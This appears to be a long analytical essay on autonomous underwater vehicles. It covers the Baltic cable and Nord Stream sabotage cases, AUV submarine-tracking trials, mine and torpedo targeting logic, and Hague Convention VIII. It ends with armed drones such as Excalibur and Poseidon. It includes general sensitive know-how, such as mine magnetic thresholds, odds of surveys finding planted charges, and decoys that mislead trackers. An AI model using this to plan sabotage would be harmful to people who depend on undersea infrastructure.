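Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) gives the court's reasoning. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and its locking mechanism worked. A drag mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian waters, so the court concluded that the anchor had gone down before the ship left those waters. The anchor crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. With the bosun's active help, the ship kept dragging it for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact.

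The prosecution did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered. The court found that both men must have known it was down, that the captain accepted this, and that the aim was to do society as much harm as possible. The verdict leaves open who lowered the anchor and whether any government was involved. Before the verdict, officials from several European countries had told Martin's outlet they were increasingly confident that the Baltic incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them.

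The Nord Stream case has taken even longer. On 26 September 2022, explosions destroyed three of the four pipelines built to carry Russian gas to Germany. Seismologists recorded when and where the blasts happened, but Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in 2024 without charging anyone. German investigators found traces of explosives on a hired yacht. The trial of Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian officer, began in Hamburg on 14 October 2026.

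According to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026), the charges concern at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each, at depths of 70 to 80 metres. On 27 October the court rejected a defence motion to end the trial. Ukraine denies involvement. The prosecution says Kuznietsov led a group of divers, an explosives expert and a boat captain, according to AFP's *Ukraine ex-military officer stands trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). If that is right, divers carried out an attack that people might have expected to require a submarine or an underwater drone.

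| Case | Cause of the damage | Status in late 2026 | Was a UUV involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream, September 2022 | Bombs | Trial under way in Hamburg | The prosecution says divers planted them |
| Eagle S, December 2024 | Dragged anchor | Appeal court ordered a trial | No |
| Fitburg, December 2025 | Dragged anchor chain and part of the anchor | Two convictions; the captain plans to appeal | No |

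Nobody has publicly established that a UUV caused damage in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that UUVs have not interfered with other cables, because these cases became public when something broke, and a UUV that planted a listening device or a dormant charge would not interrupt the signal.

An incident in the Arctic shows why this worries governments. In April, Britain's John Healey revealed in *Defence Secretary No9 speech* (2026) that allies had tracked a Russian attack submarine and two vessels from GUGI, Russia's deep-sea research directorate. He said there was no evidence of damage to cables or pipelines and that allies would be able to verify this, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK tracked three Russian submarines in North Atlantic for a month*. MarineLink reported that in September two unnamed Western officials told Reuters that GUGI submersibles had been rehearsing near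 Svalbard with a technology for disabling cables without leaving traces, but would not explain how it worked. GUGI has long operated crewed submersibles, and the report does not establish that these were uncrewed.

An investigation into a UUV would also lack much of the evidence that the Finnish courts relied on. A UUV would leave no 130-kilometre scar on the seabed and have no crew to give a false answer over the radio. If a submerged submarine had launched it, as Project Scylla is designed to allow, there might be no suspicious ship on the surface either.

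### From inspection to tampering

If an AUV wrongly reports a crack in a pipeline, the owner can send an ROV to look before ordering a repair. The mistake wastes some ship time. Missing a real crack is more serious, as with a missed mine, but the vehicle has not made the crack worse, and the next survey may find it.

A vehicle that cuts a cable, closes a valve or plants a charge can do the harm before anyone sees its data. If it picks the wrong cable, a hospital or a bank may lose its connection, and a repair may take months. If it leaves a charge with a timer, an inspection has to find the charge before it explodes. With surveys 90 days apart and a ten-day timer, the chance that a survey will pass over the charge in time is about 11%. If the software recognises half of such objects, the chance of finding the charge falls below 6%.

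An AUV that can find and turn a valve can be used for repair or sabotage, depending mostly on its orders. *Advancing Accessible Underwater Robotics* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which AUVs had to follow a pipeline, detect red or black markers that stood for damage, and report their positions. They then had to keep contact with the damaged area for a minute and turn a valve by 90 degrees. The markers were much easier to recognise than real damage.

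A survey chart of exposed cable likewise shows the owner where to add protection, and would show a saboteur where to cut. Surveying infrastructure in international waters is legal, but MarineLink reported that security experts regard mapping on this scale as preparation for sabotage.

The most dependable limit is to send a vehicle with no arm, no cutter and nothing it can release. It might still collide with a cable, but a software error could not make it plant a bomb. The Iver4 has an interchangeable middle section for different payloads, so its operators have to decide what it carries on each mission, and another country watching the vehicle may not be able to tell what they chose.

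Inspection work is good evidence for the precedent argument's claim that operators let AUVs work alone, even near expensive equipment. As with mine hunting, there is less evidence that the vehicles stay within their limits. The limits probably contribute to the good results, since a vehicle can measure its height above the seabed and its distance from a cable. But people can also check its reports before they act, and they would lose that safeguard if the vehicle cut a cable itself. Inspection is therefore a reasonable precedent for other AI systems whose findings people review, but a poor one for underwater sabotage or attack. To test an AUV in that role, a navy would have to let it choose and cut one of several dummy cables unsupervised, then publish how often it chose correctly.

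## Finding and following submarines

Submarines move and their crews try to avoid detection, so an AUV that hunts them has to make more of its own decisions than an AUV that inspects cables or looks for mines. NATO researchers have been testing AUVs for submarine hunting at sea since at least 2009.

### Passive, active and multistatic sonar

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the receiver's position, but a single receiver usually measures only the direction of the sound, not the distance to its source. Kemna, Hamilton and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles for littoral surveillance* (2011) that modern submarines are very quiet, while coastal waters are full of noise from ships and animals.

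Active sonar sends out a pulse, or "ping", and picks up the echo. It works against a silent submarine and gives the distance as well as the direction. But the ping reveals the transmitter, and in shallow water, sound scattered by the surface and seabed can cause false alarms.

Multistatic sonar separates the transmitter from the receivers. A ship or a buoy sends pings, and several AUVs pick up the echoes without sending any of their own. The submarine's crew can hear the source but can't tell where the receivers are. Orlando and Ehlers write in *Advances in Multistatic Sonar* that the concept is more than 50 years old.

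Each receiver can work out the submarine's position from the direction of the echo and the time since the ping. If *L* is the total distance the sound travelled, *d* the distance from receiver to source and β the angle at the receiver between the source and the submarine, the distance from receiver to submarine is:

(L² − d²) / (2(L − d cos β))

Suppose the source is 3 kilometres from the receiver, and an echo reaches the receiver six seconds after the ping is sent, from a direction at right angles to the source. The sound has travelled 9 kilometres, so the submarine is 4 kilometres from the receiver and 5 from the source. A timing error of a tenth of a second would change the submarine's calculated distance from the receiver by about 80 metres. The method fails when the submarine is roughly between source and receiver, because the ping arrives at almost the same moment as the echo and drowns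 it out.

### How an AUV follows a target

Kemna and colleagues worked at the NATO laboratory in Italy that is now the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE). In their GLINT10 trial off Elba in the summer of 2010, a 4.3-metre AUV towed a line of hydrophones (underwater microphones). A sound source moored to the seabed sent a one-second ping every 12 seconds. The target was an echo repeater, a device that recorded each ping and played it back louder two seconds later. A research ship towed the repeater or held it still.

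The AUV's software detected echoes on board. It combined the hydrophone signals to separate sounds by direction, searched each direction for a copy of the ping, and kept any echo that stood out enough from the background.

To track objects, the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) linked echoes from successive pings into estimates of each object's position and movement. A straight line of hydrophones can't distinguish left from right, so every echo produced a second, false contact on the opposite side. After 15 updates the AUV turned by 30 degrees. The true contact stayed in place, but the direction of the false one swung by 60 degrees, which normally broke its track. The AUV waited another 15 updates before choosing a track to follow, so the whole process took about six minutes.

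The software ranked tracks by the strength of their echoes and how long they had lasted, then followed the highest-ranked one. It did not try to classify them. The AUV sent its tracks to the command ship by acoustic modem.

Repositioning was the most sophisticated step. Four times a second, the software considered every heading at half-degree intervals and predicted how uncertain the target's position would be at the next ping. If σₓ and σᵧ are the expected errors east–west and north–south, the score for a heading was:

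1 / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)

A heading with expected errors of 200 and 300 metres would score almost twice as high as one with errors of 300 and 400 metres. The hydrophones measure direction best when the target is side-on to them, so the AUV circled the stationary target at roughly 1,650 metres instead of approaching it.

This was a fairly pure case of bounded autonomy. The AUV chose its own heading using the MOOS-IvP software, but people had fixed its speed, depth, area and maximum time. One of the software's behaviours limited sharp turns to protect the towed cable, and it had twice the weight of the others.

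| Run | Target | Tracks formed | Tracks followed | Updates spent following the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stationary | 37 | 7 | 144 of 149 (97%) |
| 2 | Stationary | 40 | 10 | 133 of 149 (89%) |
| 3 | Stationary | 36 | 1 | 149 of 149 (100%) |
| 4 | Moving at 2 metres per second | 14 | 1 | 149 of 149 (100%) |

The researchers counted a track as on target if it was mostly within 500 metres of the target. In the first run, a configuration error cut off data about the position of the hydrophones. In the second, the artificial echo was loud enough to distort the estimate of its direction, so the researchers turned it down.

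Simulations with a stationary target had produced only about four tracks per run, compared with 36 to 40 at sea, which is a good reason to be cautious about results from simulation alone. The sea results are limited too, because they come from only four runs with an unusually loud target. Kemna and colleagues thought their way of ranking tracks would probably not be good enough against a real submarine.

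### Planning ahead, and real submarines

The GLINT10 software planned only one ping ahead, so it could miss a route that was worse at first but better later. In its COLLAB13 trial, CMRE tested software that compared sequences of headings. Five possible headings at each of six steps make 15,625 sequences, so the researchers had to simplify the search to run it on the AUV's computer. The AUV would start on the best sequence, then plan again as new echoes arrived.

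*Results from COLLAB13 sea trial on tracking underwater targets with AUVs* (Ferri, Munafo and colleagues, 2014) reported that letting the AUV choose its own course worked better than sending it along preset lines. *An Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Data-Driven Control Strategy for Target Tracking* (Ferri, Munafo and LePage, 2018) described this as the first successful sea demonstration of such a complex forward planner running on AUVs in real time. This is good evidence that an AUV can usefully choose its own course. But the software's aim was to reduce the error in the target's estimated position, which doesn't require telling a submarine from a whale.

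Real submarines have also taken part in trials. Two of the laboratory's AUVs joined NATO's Proud Manta exercise in 2012, alongside five submarines. An Italian submarine served as a realistic target in October 2014, according to DefenceTalk's *NATO's next generation autonomous systems in action in the Ligurian Sea* (2014). In that trial, an AUV handled detection while a wave-powered surface vehicle relayed messages. Another Italian submarine took part in CMRE's COLD 25 trial in 2025. The announcements of these trials give no detection rates or counts of false tracks, so the trials add less evidence than the presence of a real submarine might suggest.

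Researchers have also returned to passive sonar, which needs no transmitter. *Passive Multi-Sensor Fusion for Tracking Underwater Targets* (Soldi, Ferri and colleagues, 2024) combined directions measured by two AUVs and two seabed sensors during a 2022 exercise in Portugal. At the September 2025 edition of the exercise, eleven underwater gliders located a target in near-real time, according to *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations* by JASCO Applied Sciences, one of the companies involved. The target was another AUV, not a submarine.

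### From trials to operations

In 2010 the US defence research agency, DARPA, began a programme to build an uncrewed vessel that could trail a quiet diesel-electric submarine for months. It launched the 40-metre Sea Hunter in 2016 and handed it to the Office of Naval Research in 2018. Sea Hunter travels on the surface, so its operators can reach it by radio and satellite. DARPA published no results of a long pursuit of a real submarine. A separate DARPA programme tested a deep-diving UUV called SHARK and a set of passive sensors for the ocean floor, both meant to detect submarines from below.

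Britain's Atlantic Bastion plan, which came out of its 2025 defence review, would link uncrewed vessels and sensors with warships and aircraft to find submarines in the North Atlantic. Much of it is not yet in place, and in 2026 the government was still consulting industry about a fleet of large underwater drones.

NATO researchers adapted a network of uncrewed systems and sent it to support the Baltic Sentry patrols in June 2025 (CMRE, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare*). This was closer to an operation than a trial, but CMRE does not report that the network found a submarine. In June 2026 NATO began an 18-month series of experiments in the far north, according to Naval Today's *NATO kicks off TFX-Arctic to test uncrewed systems in High North* (2026).

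The exercise Dynamic Manta 2026 tested an uncrewed vessel, also a surface vessel, against real submarines. *NATO's Dynamic Manta exercise demonstrates unmanned ASW integration* (Yaylali, 2026) called this a step beyond earlier experiments. According to promotional text in Ocean Robotics Planet's *Issue 43*, BlueWhale, a large UUV, has detected submarines in several seas, but this was also in exercises.

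Almost all of the public record of UUVs hunting submarines comes from trials and exercises. Navies may have secret operational results, but nobody can cite those as a precedent. Apart from torpedoes, no UUV is publicly known to have attacked a submarine under way. The submarine that Ukraine said it hit with an underwater drone at Novorossiysk in December 2025 was moored.

### What a delay costs

If an AUV detects a submarine moving at 5 knots and two hours pass before anyone can act on the report, the submarine could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of the detection point, an area of about 314 square nautical miles (1,080 square kilometres). The area is π(vt)² for a speed *v* and a delay *t*, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

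| Delay | How far the submarine could go | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 26 seconds | 67 metres | 0.004 square nautical miles |
| 30 minutes | 2.5 nautical miles | 20 square nautical miles |
| 2 hours | 10 nautical miles | 314 square nautical miles |
| 12 hours | 60 nautical miles | 11,310 square nautical miles |

A sensor that could detect the submarine from 2 nautical miles away would cover about 13 square nautical miles. After two hours, it would take at least 25 such sensors to cover the whole area where the submarine could be. If the AUV had measured the submarine's course to within 15 degrees on either side, and the submarine kept to that course, the area would shrink to 26 square nautical miles, but a crew that has heard a ping has good reason to turn.

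The first row is the travel time for a message and its reply over a 20-kilometre acoustic link. With a relay that close, a person could easily direct the search. The two-hour delay arises when the AUV has no relay or stays silent to remain hidden.

The AUV can't simply follow the submarine until someone answers. The GLINT10 vehicle had a top speed of 2.3 knots and a battery that lasted seven hours. If a submarine started 1 nautical mile from the vehicle and moved directly away at 5 knots, a detection range of 5 nautical miles would let the AUV keep contact for only about an hour and a half. Larger vehicles have more endurance, but extra speed drains the battery quickly and makes more noise.

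Waiting for a person to decide would often mean losing the submarine, which puts pressure on planners to let the drone decide on board. The case for this is strong when the drone is choosing a course, because a wrong turn wastes some battery power and perhaps loses the contact. A commander could make the same argument about delay for firing a torpedo, but a mistake there might kill a whole crew. Whether it is acceptable to lose the submarine by waiting depends on the war and the target, and planners can't settle that question with better tracking software.

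### Why submarines are hard to classify

Crews can check a suspected mine with a camera, but they rarely get a picture of a submerged submarine, so people and software have to rely on sound and movement.

The Doppler effect can help distinguish a submarine from a rock. A submarine approaching a stationary active sonar at 5 knots raises the pitch of a 2,800-hertz echo by about 10 hertz, while a rock leaves it unchanged. But a submarine that has stopped or is crossing at right angles also leaves the pitch unchanged, and a whale can shift it. Submarines are also rare among sonar contacts, so false alarms are at least as much of a problem as in mine hunting.

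People have made these mistakes too. During the Falklands War in 1982, British crews attacked many false contacts, some of them probably whales, and never hit the Argentine submarine San Luis.

A submarine's crew can also deceive the hunter with decoys, some of which pick up a sonar ping and send back an imitation echo. The target in GLINT10 did essentially the same thing, so the two perfect runs in that trial show that the AUV could steadily follow an artificial echo. In a war, an enemy might want the AUV to follow a decoy in the same way.

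Even correctly identifying a submarine's type may not show whose it is. The four submarines in Dynamic Manta 2026 belonged to Italy, Greece and Turkey, and all were German designs. Russia, China, India and Iran have all operated Russian-built Kilo-class boats. Recordings of individual submarines can help, but only if the recordings are up to date. The contact might also be an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV). Naval News' *Ultra Maritime Tests Integrated ASW and Counter-UUV Sonar System* (2026), a company press release, describes sonar that detected and tracked UUVs in an American exercise.

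CMRE has used AI to classify submarines, and its *2020 Annual Report* (2021) called the work so successful that many countries wanted to adopt it. Their interest is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the AI misclassifies unfamiliar submarines that are trying to hide.

The worst error would involve nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans had correctly judged the submarine to be Soviet, but they didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

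### Could tracking unsettle nuclear deterrence?

Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy can't easily find them. Even if a surprise attack destroyed everything on land, the submarines could retaliate, so nobody has much reason to attack first.

A government that thought an enemy was persistently tracking its missile submarines might fear losing them all at the start of a war. It might then put its missiles on higher alert, give commanders more freedom to launch them, or use them early in a crisis. This could happen even if no one intended to threaten the missiles. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in 1982 that a conventional naval war could endanger Soviet missile submarines and lead to nuclear escalation. An underwater drone that couldn't distinguish a missile submarine from an attack submarine would add to that danger, particularly if it were armed.

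Some people expect the sea to become much easier to search. RMIT University's *Australia's Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles* refers to a trend towards detection across entire oceans. CMRE listed "Transparent Ocean" among the technologies relevant to its work, but the listing is not evidence that anyone can detect submarines on that scale.

The usual reply is that the sea is vast and bends sound. Covering a patrol area of a million square nautical miles would take nearly 13,000 sensors if each could detect a missile submarine 5 nautical miles away. Layers of different temperature and salinity cause the bending, which can hide a submarine from a nearby receiver. The Royal Navy's *North Atlantic anti submarine defences bolstered after NATO workout* (2026) notes that these conditions matter both to submarines and to the forces hunting them. In February 2009 a British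 and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

This reply is persuasive about searching the open ocean, but a hunter could start in a smaller area. According to Tokarick, the US Navy's 2004 plan gave its largest UUVs a secret mission called "hold at risk", which meant monitoring submarines as they left port or passed through a narrow strait. Six of the same sensors could cover a gap 60 nautical miles wide. The hunters would then have to follow the submarine for weeks, and no published UUV trial has come close to that.

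An attacker would also need to track every missile submarine at sea at the same moment. If there were four, and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of tracking each, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one was free to retaliate. The danger is greater for a country like Britain, which often has only one at sea.

Fear that UUVs can track submarines could do harm well before the technology works. If a government found several foreign UUVs outside its submarine base, it would have to guess whether they were mapping the seabed or waiting for a submarine to leave, and the same vehicles might be able to do both.

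## Mines, torpedoes and armed underwater drones

The AUVs that followed targets in NATO's trials carried no weapons. Nearly all the machines that have attacked underwater without a human in the loop have been mines or torpedoes, which navies have used for well over a century. They are much simpler than modern AUVs, but only they have a long record of killing people without human supervision. Their victims include passengers on neutral ships and the crews of submarines hit by their own torpedoes.

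### What makes a mine explode

A traditional contact mine floats below the surface on a mooring cable and has soft lead horns, each with a glass tube of acid inside. When a ship bends a horn, the glass breaks, the acid runs into a dry battery, and the current sets off the explosive. The battery can't run down beforehand, so the mine may stay dangerous for decades.

An influence mine fires without contact. It usually lies on the seabed and reacts to a ship's magnetic field, its noise, or the slight drop in water pressure under a moving hull. A typical one works like this:

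1. The crew sets its timers and sensitivity, then drops it.
2. A pressure switch confirms that the mine is deep enough. A clock keeps it inactive for hours or days, so that the minelayer can get away.
3. One sensor that uses little power stays on and wakes the others when it detects a possible ship.
4. The firing circuit checks whether the readings fit a preset pattern, such as a magnetic field that rises and falls at the rate expected of a passing ship.
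5. If the crew has set a ship counter to five, the mine ignores the first four matches.
6. On the fifth, it explodes when the readings suggest that the ship is close enough.
7. If no ship sets it off, another timer eventually disables the firing circuit or drains the battery. This is called self-neutralisation.

Step 4 is the nearest the mine comes to choosing a target, and the choice can be crude. A ship's magnetic disturbance, for example, weakens roughly with the cube of distance. Suppose a merchant ship produces 1,600 nanotesla at 20 metres and 200 at 40 metres. A mine set to fire at 100 nanotesla will react to the ship within about 50 metres, but a fishing boat with a tenth of the ship's field would have to come within 23 metres. If the mine lies 30 metres below both vessels, it will explode under the ship but not under the boat.

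But the setting selects ships by the strength of their magnetic field, whether they are military or civilian. Many warships carry electric coils that reduce their magnetic field. A warship that started with the same field as the merchant ship and cut it to an eighth would set off the mine only within 25 metres. The mine would therefore sink the merchant ship but not the warship.

In November 1939, German magnetic mines, working as designed, sank the Dutch liner Simon Bolivar off the English coast and killed more than 80 people, although the Netherlands was neutral.

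### How a torpedo finds its target

Early torpedoes ran in a straight line at a set depth. Homing torpedoes, which came into use in 1943, steer themselves towards a target. One of the first was the American Mark 24, which the Navy called a "mine" to hide what it was. An aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived. The torpedo circled at a set depth until its four hydrophones picked up enough propeller noise, then steered towards the sound. In about 200 attacks, Mark 24s sank 37 submarines.

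The Mark 24 would also have homed on the propellers of Allied ships, so its designers added a depth limit. If the torpedo rose to within 12 metres of the surface, it broke off the attack and went back to circling. This was a good limit because the torpedo could measure depth easily and the ships that needed protection were all at the surface. It did not protect friendly submarines, so commanders had to keep them out of the area.

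Before firing a modern torpedo such as the Mk 48, the crew tracks a contact, estimates its course and speed, and enters a route, a search area and upper and lower depth limits. After launch, the torpedo has to travel a set distance before it can search or arm its warhead, which protects the submarine that fired it. It then sends out pings or listens, often weaving from side to side to cover more water. If an echo persists and moves like a vessel, the torpedo closes in and explodes under the hull. If it loses the target, it can turn round and search again until its fuel runs out.

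A thin wire connects the Mk 48 torpedo to the submarine that fired it. While the wire holds, the crew can redirect the torpedo or shut it down, so there is a human on the loop. If the wire breaks, the torpedo normally continues the attack on its own, though this would be an alarming response to lost contact in most other machines.

Navies trust the limits programmed into torpedoes enough to test them on their own crews. In a three-day trial described by the Royal Navy (2021), HMS Talent fired the upgraded Spearfish torpedo at itself three times, after engineers had programmed the weapon to pass the submarine safely. Three safe passes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, so stronger evidence has to come from the many other runs a torpedo makes during development.

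### CAPTOR

CAPTOR was a mine that could attack submarines at a distance because its capsule, anchored in deep water, held a Mark 46 homing torpedo. According to public descriptions, the mine's passive sonar ignored surface ships, and once it had matched a sound to a submarine, it used active sonar to measure the distance. If the submarine was in range, the capsule opened and the torpedo swam out, searched for the submarine and homed in on it.

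The last human decision before the launch was to lay the mine, perhaps months earlier, with the sound signatures and timers the crew had loaded.

CAPTOR also selected its target in two stages. The mine compared the sound with its stored signatures, but once released, the torpedo relied on its own, simpler sonar. If two submarines were nearby, the mine could have recognised one and the torpedo hit the other. The same problem would arise with any drone that identifies a target and then releases a separate homing weapon.

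CAPTOR has no publicly known combat record, so nobody can say how often this would have happened. The main protection for friendly submarines was probably to keep them away from the minefield.

### When the limits failed

On the night of 24–25 October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo, an electric Mark 18, broke the surface and circled left. The captain, Richard O'Kane, tried to swing the stern out of its path, but it hit the submarine about 20 seconds after launch. Of the 87 men on board, 78 died. Another American submarine, Tullibee, had probably been sunk by its own torpedo seven months earlier.

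The Mark 18 torpedo had no homing system, so it could not have sunk Tang by mistaking it for a target. A jammed rudder or a faulty gyroscope could explain the loss, but nobody recovered the torpedo, so the cause is unconfirmed.

The usual protection against a torpedo hitting the submarine that fired it is a device that shuts the torpedo down if it turns too far from its launch course. This works well for a torpedo meant to run straight, but a homing torpedo may need to turn round, so its designers may also need to set a protected zone around the submarine. Once the guidance wire has broken, the torpedo can't track the submarine, which moves about 3 kilometres in ten minutes at 10 knots. The safety device also needs its own measurement of heading, because a fault in a shared gyroscope could give both the device and the steering a false reading.

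The most common failure of mines is that they stay active after the fighting ends. In June 1948, three years after the war in Europe ended, the Danish passenger ship Kjøbenhavn hit a leftover mine off Jutland and sank, killing 48 people.

Self-neutralisation reduces this danger but can't remove it, because timers and switches sometimes fail. In 1918, the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. If each had carried a device that worked 99% of the time, about 700 would have stayed live. Clearance crews would still have had to treat every mine as live, because a neutralised mine looks the same as a live one from the outside.

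Moored mines can also break loose. In 2022, during Russia's war against Ukraine, mines drifted across the Black Sea as far as the approaches to the Bosphorus, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. That September, one blew a hole in a Romanian minesweeper whose crew had been trying to neutralise it. A working safety switch would have disarmed the mine when its cable went slack.

### The 1907 convention as a lost-contact rule

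Governments had tried to prevent exactly this more than a century earlier. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking ships after the peace, and China's delegation told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that they had killed five or six hundred Chinese people. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, on automatic contact mines. Its first article sets three rules:

| Weapon | When it must become harmless | What can trigger this |
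|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | Within an hour of the person who laid it losing control of it | A clock |
| Moored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose | A slack mooring cable |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its target | The end of its run, when it can flood and sink |

These rules cover lost contact, and they were written before anyone had a radio link to a weapon. They require a weapon to become harmless once people lose control of it or it moves from where they put it. Engineers in 1907 could build all three triggers because none of them required recognising a ship.

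The convention is much weaker on mines that stay on their moorings, although the crew that laid them can't control them once it sails away. Governments only have to "do their utmost" to make these mines harmless within a limited time. As soon as military needs permit, they must warn shipping about minefields they no longer watch. After the war, they must do their utmost to remove the mines they laid.

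The convention forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of stopping commercial shipping, but a government can nearly always claim a second aim. It covers only contact mines, so it did not apply to the influence mines that sank the Simon Bolivar. It also binds the countries in a war only if all of them have joined, and Russia never did.

For torpedoes, the rule applies only after a miss. It does not limit which ships a torpedo may hit before then, an omission that hardly mattered when torpedoes ran straight for a few minutes. It is also unclear when a homing torpedo counts as having missed. If it passes behind a frigate, turns round and homes in on a ferry, its designers could say it was still on its first attack.

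### Sub Sea Baby at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, there was an explosion beside a submarine moored in the Russian port of Novorossiysk. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk (video)*, underwater drones called Sub Sea Baby had critically damaged the vessel, a diesel-electric Kilo-class submarine that can launch cruise missiles, and effectively put it out of action.

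Russia acknowledged the attack but denied any damage. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Claims It Hit Russian Submarine in Wartime First* reported that, according to a Black Sea Fleet spokesman, an attempted sabotage with an unmanned underwater vehicle had failed. This statement is useful evidence that Ukraine used an underwater drone, because the drone does not appear in Ukraine's video and TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) could not independently verify its use.

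The damage is harder to establish. Satellite pictures in TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) show that the blast destroyed a substantial part of the pier. Observers placed the centre of the blast less than 20 metres from the visible end of the submarine, and the actual stern was closer because it lies under water. The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) says the pictures support Russia's denial but do not prove it. But a drone that hits a pier can damage the rudders and propeller of a submarine a few metres away.

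Later evidence favours Ukraine's account. *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine* (Plunkett and Barton, 2025) reports that two other submarines moored nearby soon moved, while the one closest to the strike stayed and appeared to sit low at the stern. Four days after the attack it seemed to be leaking fuel, according to Kyiv Post's *Satellite Pix*. The Insider's *Russian submarine attacked by Ukrainian drones in Novorossiysk in December* reports that it was still in the same place on 19 January, by which time Russia had begun to repair the pier. Russia's video of the supposedly undamaged submarine did not show its stern.

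Some damage to the submarine is likely, but nobody outside Russia has shown how much. A submarine might stay in port for five weeks for other reasons, such as maintenance already under way. Sources also disagree about which submarine it was. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show Russian sub still hasn't moved* (2026) identified it as the Kolpino, but a former Belgian naval officer quoted by The Insider thought it was most likely the Alrosa.

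How the drone reached the submarine matters more to the precedent argument. The Security Service said its military counterintelligence directorate and the Ukrainian Navy were responsible, but did not say how the drone was guided or when anyone gave the final order. Kyiv Post wrote that operators drove the drone past the harbour barriers. It also cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which thought the operators had to steer it through a near-maze of obstacles and described this as a new level of remote control.

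If that is right, a person was in the loop, and the attack is evidence about remote control rather than autonomy. The operators would have needed a link to the drone, perhaps through an antenna at the surface or a fibre-optic cable. They may also have been able to see the target, since Ukraine's video seems to come from a fixed camera inside the harbour.

The drone could also have made the trip without a person steering it. The submarine was moored, so a planner could have entered its position before launch. After travelling 20 kilometres under water, a drone with a good navigation system would typically miss its destination by 20 to 100 metres. A blast some 20 metres from the visible hull is equally consistent with such an error and with a person steering through murky water. In either case, people had chosen the target beforehand, so the drone did not have to distinguish a warship from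 a ferry.

### Excalibur's torpedo

On 13 September 2026, the British drone submarine Excalibur fired an exercise Mk 48 torpedo on a British test range off the west coast of Scotland. An exercise torpedo runs like a real one but has no explosive warhead. The US Navy called the event a proof-of-concept launch of an exercise torpedo, while the British government announced a historic live firing, according to *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026).

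The trial was meant only to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections between an American torpedo and a British vehicle. That is real progress for a vehicle of only 19 tonnes carrying a 1.7-tonne weapon, and it came quickly. The US Navy's rapid capabilities office had approved the work, called Project Broadsword, only in February, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026).

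The published accounts do not disclose who gave the command to fire, how it reached the vehicle, or whether Excalibur was submerged and out of contact at the time. They also mention no target that Excalibur had to find. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reported that engineers had fitted a special management system to "fire and control" the torpedo. That description does not establish whether a person had to approve the launch.

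The word "control" matters because the wire from a Mk 48 on a crewed submarine leads back to people who can call off the attack. On Excalibur, the wire would lead to a computer, which could direct the torpedo with no person able to intervene unless the vehicle had a working link to its operators. Nobody has disclosed whether the torpedo in the trial used its wire.

The Royal Navy tested long-distance communication with its uncrewed submarine Excalibur in 2025 and launched a torpedo from it in 2026. No published trial has combined the two, so there is no public evidence that a distant operator could stop an attack by a submerged Excalibur. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that the next project, CUTLASS, will include command and control and will use Anduril's larger Dive-XL.

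### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. President Putin announced it in 2018. O'Connor reports that in July 2026 Putin said work on the drone had reached its final stage and it would soon be ready for combat alert. North Korea claims to have tested its own nuclear-capable underwater drone, Haeil.

Poseidon's likely targets are ports and coastal cities, which don't move, so it may have to navigate a very long way by itself without choosing a target. A ballistic missile similarly flies to coordinates that people have selected.

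The main difference between Poseidon and an intercontinental missile is travel time. The missile arrives in about half an hour. Outside estimates put Poseidon's range at around 10,000 kilometres, a distance it would cover in seven and a half days at 30 knots, or in just over two days at 100 knots, which is near the top of published speed estimates. In that time, a government could agree to a ceasefire and then have to recall a nuclear weapon from the deep ocean.

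Russia hasn't disclosed whether it could recall Poseidon after launch. A very low frequency (VLF) broadcast might carry a recall order, but Russia couldn't tell whether Poseidon had received it. Poseidon would also need a rule for whether to continue, wait or disarm if it received no signal. If the rule were to disarm, an enemy could defeat Poseidon by destroying the transmitters, so Russia has a strong military reason to prefer one of the more dangerous options.

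| Vehicle | Who decided to attack | Last human decision | What officials have disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub Sea Baby | Ukraine's Security Service and Navy | Launch, or a steering command near the target | The units involved, but not the guidance or the moment of decision |
| Excalibur | No attack; presumably trial staff ordered the firing | Unknown | The date, place and type of torpedo, but not who gave the command or how |
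| Poseidon | No attack; presumably the president would decide | Launch, or later if Russia can recall it | Nothing about recall or its lost-contact rule |

### Is an armed UUV only a slower torpedo?

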